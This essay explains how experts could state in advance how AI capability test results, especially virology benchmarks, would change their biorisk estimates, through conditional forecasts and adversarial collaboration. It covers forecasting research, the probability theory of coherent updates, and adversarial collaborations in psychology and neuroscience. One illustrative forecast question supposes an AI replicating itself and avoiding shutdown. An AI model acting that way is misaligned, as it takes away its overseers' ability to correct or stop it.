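# Stating in advance which AI test results would change risk estimates: conditional forecasts and adversarial collaboration

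## Why experts read the same AI test result differently, and the proposed remedy

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do, or can help a person do. AI companies and governments use these tests to judge whether a system might contribute to serious harm, but specialists who accept the same score often disagree about how much danger it indicates. One proposed remedy is for them to write down, before anyone knows the result, how each possible result would change their estimate of the risk. The idea draws on research into forecasting tournaments and on adversarial collaboration, in which opponents run a study together, a format psychologists devised for their own disputes.

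In April 2025, the non-profits SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of questions on troubleshooting virology experiments. OpenAI's model o3 scored 43.8%, while expert virologists averaged 22.1%, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*. A guest commentary published in AI Frontiers that week, *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), concluded that such models increase biological risk "by orders of magnitude". In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) agreed that the result made the worry especially credible, but they were sceptical that answers to multiple-choice questions show that a model would really help an amateur.

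Nobody in this exchange disputed the score, and better scores have not ended the disagreement. The October 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) reports the VCT finding and shortly afterwards acknowledges "still significant debate" over whether current systems would substantially help realistic attackers. By November 2026, a score of 52% only tied for third place among 13 models in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Yet the September 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) still holds that benchmark performance does not establish an ability to carry out an experiment from start to finish.

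### From a score to a risk

The result of an AI capability test bears on the chance of an epidemic only through a chain of background beliefs, which philosophers of science call auxiliary assumptions. The AI Frontiers commentary states some of these assumptions. It says that risk depends on how many people have the relevant skill, whether they intend harm and how severe the harm would be. So far a few hundred virologists from top programmes have had the skill, and they have not been inclined to start a pandemic. On this view, a deliberate release becomes far more likely if language models give the same skill to hundreds of millions of people. That conclusion also assumes that a high VCT score reflects a real skill, that the model passes the skill on to whoever asks, and that some recipients want to use it and lack nothing else they need.

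A sceptic can question any of these points. The score itself may mislead. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* lists leaked answers, which inflate a score, and weak elicitation, where testers fail to draw out all that a model can do, which lowers it. A layperson may not know what to ask, as an essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence pointed out before the VCT existed. They may also lack tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and that is hard to convey in text. Ho and Berg add that laboratory infrastructure is expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed, though they also note the counterargument that quite a lot of people already have access to it. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University observes in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that having the skills does not necessarily mean wanting to use a bioweapon. The United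 States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biology and biomedicine a year, yet attacks remain extremely rare.

The difficulty of laboratory work does not by itself rebut the claim that an AI system has multiplied risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attempt succeeds only if the person gets past a planning hurdle, which 10% manage, and a laboratory hurdle, which 1% manage. If the two are independent, one attempt in a thousand succeeds. If an AI system then raises the first figure to 50%, the chance of success rises fivefold, however small the second figure is. To dispute that increase, a sceptic has to argue that planning ability was never scarce, that the test does not measure it, or that the hurdles are not independent. For example, the few who can do the laboratory work may be trained biologists who would have managed the planning anyway. The model would then help only people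 who go on to fail in the laboratory, and the risk would not change.

Direct evidence on these links is hard to get. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers who study AI help with weapons development may inadvertently violate security laws or treaties, and governments classify much of the relevant data. Researchers therefore often use harmless stand-in tasks to measure uplift, the improvement in people's performance that comes from access to an AI system. This adds another auxiliary assumption, that results on the harmless task carry over to the dangerous one. Evidence for one link can also fail to support the next. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites a 2026 study in which novices with a language model were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet, but the tasks were computer-based. The review suggests from this result that uplift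 may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work.

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) called for more precise threat models (accounts of how AI would raise the risk of physical harm) and sounder tests of them. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates the risk in explicit steps. It considers a scenario in which AI raises by 10 percentage points the share of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering who could synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza, and also enables them to design worrying plans of attack. In that scenario, the annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (generalist forecasters with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments) reviewed the work and reached similar medians, with high uncertainty. Because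 the steps are explicit, a reader who rejects the 1.0% can point to the step they disagree with. But the calculation starts from a 10-point rise in what graduates can do, which question-and-answer tests don't measure.

Without such a document, each side can choose which link to stress after seeing a result, and both can use the same link to support their case. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* argues that assessments of AI-driven threats often underestimate tacit knowledge. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue nearly the reverse, that assessments relying on tacit knowledge may create a false sense of security. The matter was still open in October 2026, when Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, described the question of how AI could help someone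 without tacit knowledge as a "common crux of criticism". A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's view of the larger dispute.

### Committing before the result

In the simpler of the two remedies, each expert works alone and gives conditional forecasts. A conditional forecast is the probability of a harm assuming that a stated event happens, such as a model passing a test. The expert also gives a baseline risk, which is the probability of the same harm without assuming any condition. The difference between the two numbers is the update, which is how much the expert expects to change their estimate if the event occurs.

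Much of this work comes from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which collects predictions about AI, nuclear weapons and other large risks from panels of experts and skilled forecasters. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who co-wrote FRI's study of biological risk, is known for the Good Judgment Project. That project's government-funded tournaments showed that ordinary people could match or beat experts in some domains, as FRI's research director recounts in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*.

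*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) asked experts and superforecasters to estimate the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

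Pre-registration means recording forecasts, or a plan of analysis, before the data are available. Resolution means deciding, by rules fixed beforehand, whether a forecast event happened. In a resurvey, the organisers ask the same forecasters their questions again after a result is known, so they can compare how forecasters said they would change their estimates with how they actually did.

An expert who forecasts before knowing the result cannot pick the factor that suits it, and has to weigh intent, equipment, skill and everything else in a single number. But the number does not show how the expert weighed them, and when the result arrives, the expert can still object that the test differed from the one they had imagined.

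Adversarial collaboration, the second remedy, partly addresses that problem. People with opposing views agree on the question, the test and what each result would mean. They look for a crux that both sides accept, whereas an expert working alone may have to forecast on a question they consider irrelevant. The Planned Obsolescence essay proposes something similar, urging people to agree in advance on tests hard and realistic enough to justify costly action. It suggests a randomised controlled trial in which non-experts would try to produce a relatively harmless virus, with half randomly assigned to work with an AI mentor and half with only the internet.

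Even so, the essay predicts disagreement over who counts as a non-expert, and over whether drastic measures would be justified if 5% of participants succeeded or only if 50% did. SecureBio similarly worries that a well-run uplift study that finds uplift in novices may not sway a decision-maker who mostly fears people with some training. Opponents who design the trial together can raise such objections before anyone spends the millions of dollars a large trial costs.

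### Dates, study results and changes in risk

An expert can predict when a capability will arrive, the result of a particular study, or how a given result would change their estimate of risk. Discussions of forecasting records often don't distinguish these predictions. Most participants in the FRI survey got a date wrong: they expected AI to match the top virologists only after 2030, but o3 had done so by April 2025. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a project that asked for the other two kinds of prediction. Respondents predicted how many novices in a laboratory trial would succeed with and without language models, and pre-registered how different outcomes would change their estimates of the risk of a major outbreak.

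An expert can be good at predicting when AI capabilities will arrive without being good at judging how they affect risk, and vice versa. An expert might expect a capability in 2030 and think it would multiply the risk of an epidemic by five. If it arrives in 2025, the expert was wrong about the date but not necessarily about the risk, and to be consistent should now raise their estimate of the current risk. A colleague who predicted 2025 exactly may think the capability makes no difference to the risk. The colleague's better record on dates is some evidence of good judgement about AI progress, but very little evidence of good judgement about epidemics.

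The three also differ in how well anyone can check them. Organisers can score forecasts of dates and study results within months or years. Forecasts of rare harms are harder to check. If the annual risk of the epidemic is 0.3%, the chance of a year without it is 99.7%; if the risk is 1.5%, the chance is 98.5%. A year without the epidemic therefore barely favours one estimate over the other. For changes in risk, the practical check is usually whether people revise their estimates as they said they would, which tests their consistency but not whether they were right.

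### What "decisive" could mean

People who call for a decisive test may have different outcomes in mind. The most demanding is convergence, where all sides end up with roughly the same estimate of the risk.

A weaker standard requires only that the gap shrink, but whether it has shrunk can depend on the measure. If a sceptic moves from 0.1% to 0.5% after a result while a concerned expert moves from 1% to 2%, the difference between them grows from 0.9 to 1.5 percentage points, but the ratio falls from ten to four. Organisers should therefore choose the measure beforehand, and should also ask what caused any narrowing. Parry and colleagues found notably closer forecasts of outbreak risk in their resurvey, but by then the respondents had seen one another's predictions as well as the trial's result, and people may move towards a group for reasons unrelated to the evidence.

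On the third meaning, the sides agree on what they still dispute, though their estimates may not move at all. Both can name the remaining crux, and each can describe the finding that would change the other's estimate. This could be very useful to someone deciding which study to fund next, but it gives a regulator no agreed figure to act on.

A rival hypothesis is that advance commitment only moves the dispute to a new question, without making it any smaller. The Planned Obsolescence essay gives an example. When models did well on tests of biology knowledge, critics replied that anyone could look the facts up. The UK AI Safety Institute then used questions that are hard to answer with a web search, and models performed about as well as PhD students, but knowing facts is not the same as being able to adapt a laboratory procedure. Tests of troubleshooting came next, and they already faced the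 objection that a layperson could not act on the advice. The essay calls the tests oddly one-directional because people are reassured when a model fails, but the dispute continues when it succeeds. Ho and Berg similarly judge that a poor benchmark score is a good sign that a model adds little risk, while a good score is "highly ambiguous".

Moving to a new question can be progress. If both sides now accept that models can troubleshoot experiments and are arguing about hands-on skill instead, they have settled something. The move counts as progress if the sceptics had named hands-on skill as an open question before the result, and if their estimates then changed by roughly the amount they had announced. An objection that appears only after the result, from people whose estimates have not changed, is much better explained by evasion.

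The disagreement may also be too fundamental for any single test to resolve. Karger, FRI's research director, distinguishes disputes that stem from different expectations for the next few years from those that stem from longer-run expectations or fundamental differences of worldview. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, sceptics tend to see change as gradual and the world as resilient, while concerned experts expect more abrupt shifts. A virology score has almost no bearing on such beliefs. If they drive the risk estimates, a protocol built around near-term tests can at most help the two sides agree on what they disagree about.

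## What a conditional forecast commits its author to: the probability theory

An expert who states a baseline risk, the probability of a test result, and the risk given that result has also committed to a fourth number: the risk if the test comes out the other way. Write R for the harm, C for the result, and P(R|C) for the probability of R given C. The law of total probability links the four numbers:

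P(R) = P(C) × P(R|C) + P(not C) × P(R|not C)

The baseline risk is thus an average of the two conditional forecasts, weighted by how likely each outcome is. FRI's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, used this law to study a disagreement over whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or unrecoverable collapse) by 2100. The study asked participants for three of the numbers and calculated the fourth. In one illustration, Alice puts the risk at 20%. She sees a 35% chance that AI will replicate itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, and would put the risk at 28% if it did. Her estimate if it didn't must be (20 − 0.35 × 28) / 0.65, or about 15.7%.

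### Limits on coherent updates

Subtracting P(R) from both sides of the law gives a rule about updates:

P(C) × [P(R|C) − P(R)] + P(not C) × [P(R|not C) − P(R)] = 0

Alice has a 35% chance of raising her estimate by 8 points and a 65% chance of lowering it by about 4.3. Multiplying each chance by the size of its change gives about 2.8 points in each direction, so the two cancel. Nobody can coherently expect a test to raise their estimate on average. Someone who expects to be more worried whatever the test finds should raise their estimate before the test.

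The rule bears on the complaint that capability tests reassure people when a model fails but settle nothing when it succeeds, because anyone who would lower their risk estimate after a failure must be prepared to raise it after a success. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk at 0.10%, gives the model a 90% chance of failing, and would lower the estimate to 0.09% if it did. The sceptic must then raise the estimate to 0.19% if the model succeeds. For a given drop after a failure, the less likely success seemed, the larger the rise must be.

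A second limit follows because the last term of the law cannot be negative. P(C) × P(R|C) can be no larger than P(R), and so:

P(C) ≤ P(R) / P(R|C)

A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% and would raise that to 1% after some result can give the result a probability of at most 10%. If they gave it 20%, their risk estimate without the result would have to be −0.125%, which is impossible. People sometimes give inconsistent answers. In *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), FRI interviewed experts to find informative questions about AI risk, and had to leave three of one interviewee's answers out of a calculation because the probabilities were logically incoherent.

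The bound explains why someone with a very low estimate will usually expect it to change very little. McCaslin and colleagues imagine a man called Adeeb who puts the risk at one in a million. He can assign at most a one-in-a-thousand chance to ever learning something that raises his estimate to 0.1%. That limit follows from his estimate, not from stubbornness. The bound also constrains people who call a result both likely and alarming. In FRI's biological risk survey, the median expert figures were 0.3% for the risk and 1.5% if AI matches top virologists. Someone who held both figures for the same year could give AI at most a 20% chance of matching top virologists by then. The medians don't have to obey this limit, since the median answers to two questions may come from different people.

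### How strong a result is as evidence

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of a result. It is the probability of seeing the result if the harm is going to happen, divided by the probability of seeing it if the harm is not. Bayes' rule takes its simplest form in odds, where a probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9:

odds of R after C = odds of R before × P(C|R) / P(C|not R)

Two experts can agree on how strongly a result counts as evidence and still be no closer in their estimates after seeing it. Suppose A puts a risk at 10%, B puts it at 1%, and both agree that a certain result has a likelihood ratio of 3. If the result occurs, A moves to 25% and B to 2.9%. The gap grows from 9 percentage points to 22, while A's odds remain eleven times B's.

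Likelihood ratios also leave out how probable the result is. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that grades language models on the questions they propose, cites this as FRI's reason for choosing a different measure. A result that would multiply everyone's odds by a hundred is a poor basis for planning research if nobody thinks it will occur. Rosenberg and colleagues call such events red flags and list them separately from the questions they expect to be informative.

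### When two people can expect a test to narrow their gap

Let A's estimate be a now, a₁ if the result occurs and a₀ if it does not, and let B's be b, b₁ and b₀. Suppose both give the result the same probability, q. The gap they should expect afterwards is:

q(a₁ − b₁) + (1 − q)(a₀ − b₀) = [q·a₁ + (1 − q)·a₀] − [q·b₁ + (1 − q)·b₀] = a − b

By the law of total probability, the expression in each pair of square brackets equals that person's present estimate. The expected gap therefore equals the present gap, whatever the test is about and however strongly either person would react. If one of the outcomes would reverse which of them has the higher estimate, the average size of the gap is larger than it is now. They may end up closer after one outcome, but then they must end up further apart after the other.

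The table gives invented figures for two questions. A and B agree on how likely the first result is and disagree about the second.

| | A's risk | B's risk | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 10% | 1% | 9 |
| **Question 1** (A and B both give the result 50%) | | | |
| Result occurs | 15% | 1.5% | 13.5 |
| Result does not occur | 5% | 0.5% | 4.5 |
| **Question 2** (A gives the result 80%, B gives it 20%) | | | |
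| Result occurs | 12% | 4% | 8 |
| Result does not occur | 2% | 0.25% | 1.75 |

On question 1 the two possible gaps average 9 points, the same as the starting gap. On question 2 the gap shrinks whichever result comes in. A expects it to narrow by the difference between A's and B's probabilities for the result, multiplied by the distance between B's two conditional forecasts, which is 0.6 × 3.75, or 2.25 points. B expects it to narrow by the same difference multiplied by the distance between A's two conditional forecasts, which is 0.6 × 10, or 6 points. If either factor is zero, that person expects no narrowing. A useful crux therefore needs people who disagree about what the test will find and who would change their risk estimates if they turned out to be wrong about it.

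The proof applies to differences in percentage points, and ratios can behave differently. If B stays at 1% while A moves from 10% to either 18% or 2% with equal probability, the gap still averages 9 points, but the ratio of A to B goes from 10 to either 18 or 2, which have a geometric mean of 6.

*Information Validates the Prior* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2020) shows that, under certain ordering conditions, Anne expects a more informative experiment to bring Bob's average estimate closer to her own initial estimate. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) restates the result as one about disagreement: people with different beliefs expect information to reduce it. This theorem is consistent with the proof because people who start with different risk estimates usually give a relevant test result different probabilities, even when they agree on how the test works. Suppose Anne and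 Bob agree that a result has an 80% chance of occurring if the harm is coming and a 20% chance if it is not. Anne, who puts the risk at 10%, gives the result a 26% chance, and Bob, who puts it at 1%, gives it about 21%. Anne expects Bob's estimate to rise from 1% to 1.2% on average, while Bob expects Anne's to fall from 10% to 8.5%. Both expect the gap to narrow, Anne by only 0.2 points and Bob by 1.5.

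That may be the usual situation when people disagree greatly about a distant harm but only slightly about next year's test results. In a summary of its AI collaboration, the Forecasting Research Institute reasons that no single question is likely to close a large gap, because if such a question existed, the two sides would already disagree less. I think both sides should predict the result of a study meant to settle their dispute before anyone funds it. If their predictions match, the study may teach each of them a great deal, but they have no reason to expect it to narrow their disagreement.

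### Value of information and value of discrimination

FRI uses one measure for how much a question matters to one person and another for how much it matters to a disagreement. Both rest on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability is from another. For a yes-or-no event, the divergence of a new estimate x from an old estimate p is:

KL(x‖p) = x·log(x/p) + (1 − x)·log((1 − x)/(1 − p))

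The value of information (VOI) is the divergence a forecaster expects once the answer is known:

VOI = P(C) × KL(P(R|C)‖P(R)) + P(not C) × KL(P(R|not C)‖P(R))

Rosenberg and colleagues interpret VOI as the expected improvement in the forecaster's log score, which is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened. They prefer a logarithmic measure because a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. Dai and colleagues show that VOI also equals the expected fall in entropy, a measure of uncertainty. VOI therefore can't exceed the entropy of the forecaster's present estimate, and only information that settled whether the harm will happen would reach that maximum. FRI reports each VOI as a percentage of it.

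Rosenberg and colleagues give two illustrative cases, one for a concerned participant and one for a sceptic. The lower rows of the table follow from the formulas with base-10 logarithms, which match FRI's published figures.

| | Concerned participant | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline risk | 25% | 1% |
| Probability of the crux | 20% | 20% |
| Risk if it happens | 6.2% | 3.37% |
| Risk if it does not | 29.7% | 0.41% |
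| Divergence if it happens | 0.0536 | 0.0076 |
| Divergence if it does not | 0.0025 | 0.0010 |
| VOI | 0.0127 | 0.0023 |
| Maximum possible VOI | 0.244 | 0.024 |
| Share of the maximum | 5.2% | 9.5% |

The concerned participant's crux would cut their estimated risk by three quarters if it happened. It probably won't, so asking about it removes only about a twentieth of their uncertainty in expectation. The sceptic's question has less than a fifth of the VOI of the concerned participant's question, but it removes a larger share of the sceptic's much smaller uncertainty. Which question is better depends on whether one compares raw VOI or the percentage of each participant's uncertainty removed.

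The value of discrimination (VOD) compares two people's disagreement now with the disagreement to expect after the answer. FRI measures disagreement in both directions, D(a, b) = KL(a‖b) + KL(b‖a), and defines:

VOD = D(a, b) − [g × D(a₁, b₁) + (1 − g) × D(a₀, b₀)]

Here g is a compromise between the two people's probabilities for the crux, with odds equal to the geometric mean of their odds (the square root of their product). A positive VOD marks a convergent crux, after which the pair should disagree less, and a negative VOD marks a divergent one. Dividing VOD by the initial disagreement gives the share of that disagreement the question is expected to remove.

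For question 2 in the invented example, odds of 4 and 1/4 combine to even odds, so g is 50%. Disagreement falls from 0.094 to either 0.041 or 0.016, and VOD is 0.065, about 70% of the starting disagreement. Measured in percentage points with the same weights, the gap falls by only 46%. For question 1, VOD is very slightly negative. KL divergence is jointly convex, so VOD is never positive when both people give the crux the same probability. The earlier result therefore also holds for FRI's measure.

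A convergent crux may still widen the disagreement under one of its outcomes. In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, Alice is 99% sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive and puts the risk of doom at 60% either way. Bob puts both AGI and doom at 1%, but would raise his estimate of doom to 60% if AGI arrived. Their disagreement, initially 1.28, would vanish if AGI arrived and grow to about 1.5 if it did not. With g, the probability of AGI, set at 50%, VOD is about 0.52. But neither of them expects a reduction of that size, because Alice is nearly certain that the disagreement will vanish and Bob is nearly certain that it will grow slightly. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) also calculates a variant of VOI that combines one group's probability for the crux with the other group's updates, which shows how much each side expects the other to learn. FRI's public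 software contains several versions of both measures, so anyone comparing scores across studies needs to check which version was used.

### Why a stated conditional may not bind

In the textbook account, a person who learns C and nothing else should adopt their old P(R|C) as their new estimate of R's probability. Real results usually come with other information, and a person can have legitimate reasons to reach a different estimate.

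**The result will be more detailed than the condition.** A conditional forecast averages over all the ways the condition could come true. Suppose A's 12% assumes that a pass has a two-thirds chance of being narrow, after which A would say 8%, and a one-third chance of being sweeping, after which A would say 20%. If the model passes narrowly, A can properly go to 8%, which is below the 10% A held before the test. In FRI's collaboration, one sceptic remarked that an AI might only barely meet the criteria of a question about dangerous capabilities. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that people who expect dangerous AI picture an alarming event when they read such a question, while people who don't may picture one that only technically meets the criteria.

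Forecasters also learn other things in the meantime. Rosenberg and colleagues did not ask how participants would update if several cruxes came true together, so the separate forecasts do not determine what anyone should believe in 2030. McCaslin and colleagues did ask their superforecasters about combinations of four questions, including the probability of each combination and the risk given it. A forecaster can legitimately depart from the stated number if they can point to the additional detail and explain why it matters. The explanation is much more convincing if they distinguished a narrow pass from a sweeping one beforehand.

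**A conditional probability can differ from a causal effect.** P(R|C) is the probability of R in the worlds where C happens, and those worlds differ from the others in many ways besides C. Rosenberg and colleagues use the example of AI regulation. New rules might reduce risk, yet a forecaster may sensibly give a higher risk if governments pass them, because governments would probably do so only after something frightening. Most participants seemed to forecast this way, taking into account what else the condition would indicate. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, makes the same point with elections. A bad economy may help the opposition win and then continue, so an opposition victory predicts a bad economy without causing it. He reports that FRI is using the strategy game Freeciv to study the difference, because a researcher can reload a saved game, change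 one thing and see what follows.

A forecast conditional on a test result should usually be read non-causally, because a benchmark score can be evidence of a risk, such as an epidemic, without causing it. The forecaster may depart from the conditional if the result came about in a way that means it no longer indicates what it normally would, for instance because a developer trained the model on the test's answers. A regulator who reads the forecast probability as the effect of a policy has misused it, and the forecaster isn't bound by that reading.

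**Auxiliary assumptions can change.** The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in the early twentieth century that an experiment never tests a hypothesis alone, only together with the other beliefs used to derive the prediction. The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine later extended the argument to knowledge as a whole. When a prediction fails, logic does not determine which belief to give up. If novices succeed in a trial with a harmless virus, a sceptic can decide that the skill does not transfer to a dangerous one. A concerned expert can likewise attribute a model's failure to testers not drawing out its full ability.

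Either may be right. The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos judged such repairs by whether they make new, checkable predictions, at least some of which succeed. A repair that only accommodates the awkward result is ad hoc. So a sceptic who now doubts the transfer of skill should either have other evidence for that doubt or name a test of transfer and state what their estimate would be if the result went against them. The second option moves the dispute to a new question, but it also commits the sceptic to a further forecast.

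**Reasonable people can disagree more after seeing the same data.** The psychologists Alan Jern, Kai-min Chang and Charles Kemp showed in 2014 that belief polarisation can be consistent with Bayesian reasoning. *Belief patterns with information processing* (2024) explains that they considered cases where the person with the stronger belief becomes more confident and the person with the weaker belief becomes less confident. *Change My View?* (2026) describes a model by Freeborn in which different starting background beliefs are enough to make this possible, even when people agree on how all the relevant beliefs depend on one another and on how reliable the evidence is.

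In an invented case, two experts, X and Y, agree that a dangerous-capability finding has a 50% chance of occurring. They also agree that the risk is 8% without the finding, 2% if it occurs and governments respond well, and 20% if it occurs and they respond badly. But X gives a good response a 90% chance and Y gives it 10%, so X starts with a risk estimate of 5.9% and Y with 13.1%. If the finding occurs, X drops to 3.8% and Y rises to 18.2%, which doubles the gap. If it doesn't occur, both put the risk at 8%. Neither has made a mistake; they diverge because they hold different beliefs about how governments would respond. *Bayesian Polarization* (2025) notes that classic results seem to rule out this sort of divergence and sets out where it is and isn't possible.

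A fall in X's risk estimate is legitimate if X announced it beforehand. It then departs only from what Y or the organisers assumed any sensible person would do. If X had promised to become more worried, X would need to show that something had since changed their view of governments. Organisers can prevent much of this confusion by asking before the test for the direction of each update and the background belief behind it.

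Probability theory offers one more check on all these cases. Because P(R|C) is an average over the details that might come with C, a forecaster cannot expect those details to push their estimate in a particular direction. Over many separate results, legitimate departures from the stated numbers should include some above and some below. If a sceptic nearly always departs downward after positive findings, or a concerned expert nearly always departs upward after negative ones, either the conditional forecasts were wrong from the start or the forecaster is avoiding them. A single result cannot show this pattern, even with many forecasters, because the same surprising detail may have moved them all.

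### Little reward for honest numbers

All of this assumes that people state what they believe, but with rare harms they lose very little by misreporting it. Suppose the true yearly risk of an epidemic is 0.3% and a forecaster reports 1.5%. Under a log score, the expected penalty for this fivefold exaggeration is about a third of the penalty for reporting that a fair coin has a 60% chance of landing heads. If extinction occurred, nobody would be left to score the forecasts. With conditional forecasts, the condition may also never occur. Alexander notes that a prediction market then has to refund the bets.

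This makes concessions easy to make. A sceptic who gives a finding a 1% chance can appear open-minded by promising to raise their estimate tenfold if it occurs, while expecting never to have to do so. Promised updates are also used to calculate the value of information (VOI), so a forecaster who overstates them makes a question look more informative than it is. Rosenberg and colleagues paid participants by the hour, whereas McCaslin and colleagues offered interviewees $1,000 if a question from their interview ranked among the most valuable, and had eight superforecasters supply the forecasts behind the ranking. The second approach separates the people who propose questions from those who rate them, but nobody can yet score the ratings.

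*Improving judgments of existential risk* proposes reciprocal scoring, in which top forecasters earn credit for predicting one another's judgements on questions that are hard to score objectively. This gives them a reason to take the task seriously, but it also rewards guessing the consensus. If everyone else shares an error, a forecaster who notices it gains nothing by reporting the truth. Dai and colleagues avoid self-reports by measuring how far prediction market prices move when a crux resolves, though this works only for events people are already trading on.

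For distant risks, the remaining option is to ask the same people again. McCaslin and colleagues list this as future work, to begin when their questions start to resolve in 2030. Even then, a resurvey can check only one of each person's two conditional forecasts, because the result either occurs or doesn't, and the forecast for the other outcome can't be tested.

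## Adversarial collaborations in psychology and neuroscience

Adversarial collaboration goes back at least to 1988, when the psychologists Gary Latham and Miriam Erez tried to find out why their experiments had produced conflicting results. Erez had found that people perform better when they help to set their own goals, whereas Latham had found that this made little difference. They designed new experiments together, with Edwin Locke as mediator. Much of the conflict arose because Latham's experimenters had explained the reason for a goal when assigning it, while Erez's had simply announced it.

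The Nobel laureate Daniel Kahneman made adversarial collaboration famous. According to *Bioethics and the value of disagreement*, he was frustrated with debates in which opponents talked past each other and cited only the evidence that suited them. In 2001, Kahneman and Ralph Hertwig published a joint study with Barbara Mellers, who acted as arbiter. They tested whether people still make a well-known error, such as thinking a woman more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, when the question is about frequencies.

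Adversarial collaborations now follow fairly standard rules. The opponents agree on exactly what question divides them and what evidence would settle it. They design the test together, and each side writes down its predictions before anyone collects data. A neutral arbiter resolves disputes about the design and may also run the analysis. Everyone publishes the results jointly, whichever side they favour. These rules make it hard to dismiss an unwelcome result by calling the test biased, but they don't require participants to say beforehand how much each result would change their views.

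### Whether participants change their minds

Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, surveyed and interviewed people who had taken part in adversarial collaborations. In spring 2022 they searched Google Scholar for projects in which competing scholars had reported new data, and added others that colleagues recommended. They contacted 87 people from 18 projects. Twenty-nine people from 13 projects took part, 24 through a ten-question survey and five through interviews. Three participants had served as arbiters. The team sorted the free-text answers into categories.

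About 34% reported a change in beliefs, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated. If all 29 answered, these percentages correspond to ten, seven and twelve people. The survey asked whether "either of you" had shifted, so someone who answered yes could have meant the opponent.

Respondents who reported no change in their views gave two main reasons. Some said the evidence had strongly supported their original hypothesis. Others said the results were inconclusive, and one noted that nothing had reached statistical significance in either direction. Both can be good reasons, since a scholar who confidently predicted a result has little to revise when it arrives, and a study with no clear finding shouldn't change anyone's view much. But the survey had no record of what respondents would have said beforehand about each possible outcome, so it can't show who was right not to change their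 mind and who was being stubborn.

In the "complicated" group, some rejected the question, arguing that scientists' personal beliefs are irrelevant to science. Others said each theory had turned out to hold under certain conditions.

The answers were also lopsided. Respondents who reported a change said either that both sides had moved about equally or that the opponent had moved towards them. Five thought their opponent hadn't moved far enough. Nobody said the results had favoured the other side, and Isch and colleagues know of no adversarial collaboration in which one side openly admitted thorough defeat. An arbiter of several projects defended the participants, saying that the results so far hadn't warranted a complete change of mind and tended to show that both sides had exaggerated. Mixed results would explain why nobody changed sides, but they explain less well why nobody thought the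 evidence leaned even slightly the other way. That could be due to motivated reasoning, or to self-selection if people whose theories did badly were less willing to answer the survey or to enter such a project.

The sample is probably biased in favor of the method in other ways. Every respondent came from a project that had led to a publication or was close to one. The search found two teams that had abandoned their joint paper and published separately, but nobody from an abandoned project replied. Tetlock and Clark have also taken part in adversarial collaborations.

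Within those limits, participants were positive about the research, though not about their opponents' theories. Most found the work harder than an ordinary project. Most also thought the result was better than their other publications, and nobody thought it was worse. Twenty-seven of the 29 would do it again, though nine of them only in particular circumstances. One respondent's team found that its own analytical choice had partly caused the contradiction with an existing model, much as Latham and Erez had traced theirs to the instructions. Respondents advised choosing open-minded opponents, appointing an arbiter both sides trust and putting agreements in writing. One urged future participants to record their "conditional beliefs" along with their predictions, a record the survey lacked.

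### Two theories of consciousness

The Cogitate Consortium, a group of laboratories, followed most of this advice on a much larger scale. *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, February 2023) presents the plan. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, Nature, 2025) reports the results.

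Integrated information theory (IIT) identifies consciousness with a network's ability to influence itself, and its supporters expect to find the right kind of network mainly towards the back of the brain. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain amplifies the information and broadcasts it widely. In this theory, that process, called ignition, depends especially on the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain.

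The experiment involved 256 people. They viewed faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each visible for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds, and watched for a few specified targets. The laboratories recorded brain activity with functional MRI, magnetoencephalography (which picks up the brain's magnetic fields) and electrodes inside the skulls of 34 epilepsy patients. Researchers with no stake in either theory collected and analysed the data. Before data collection began, the theories' proponents had agreed on three predictions, criteria for passing and failing, and how to interpret the outcomes.

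| Question | IIT's prediction | Workspace theory's prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does brain activity reveal what a person sees? | At the back; adding prefrontal data won't help | In the prefrontal cortex too | Both areas revealed category, such as face or object. Only the back clearly revealed which way a face was turned |
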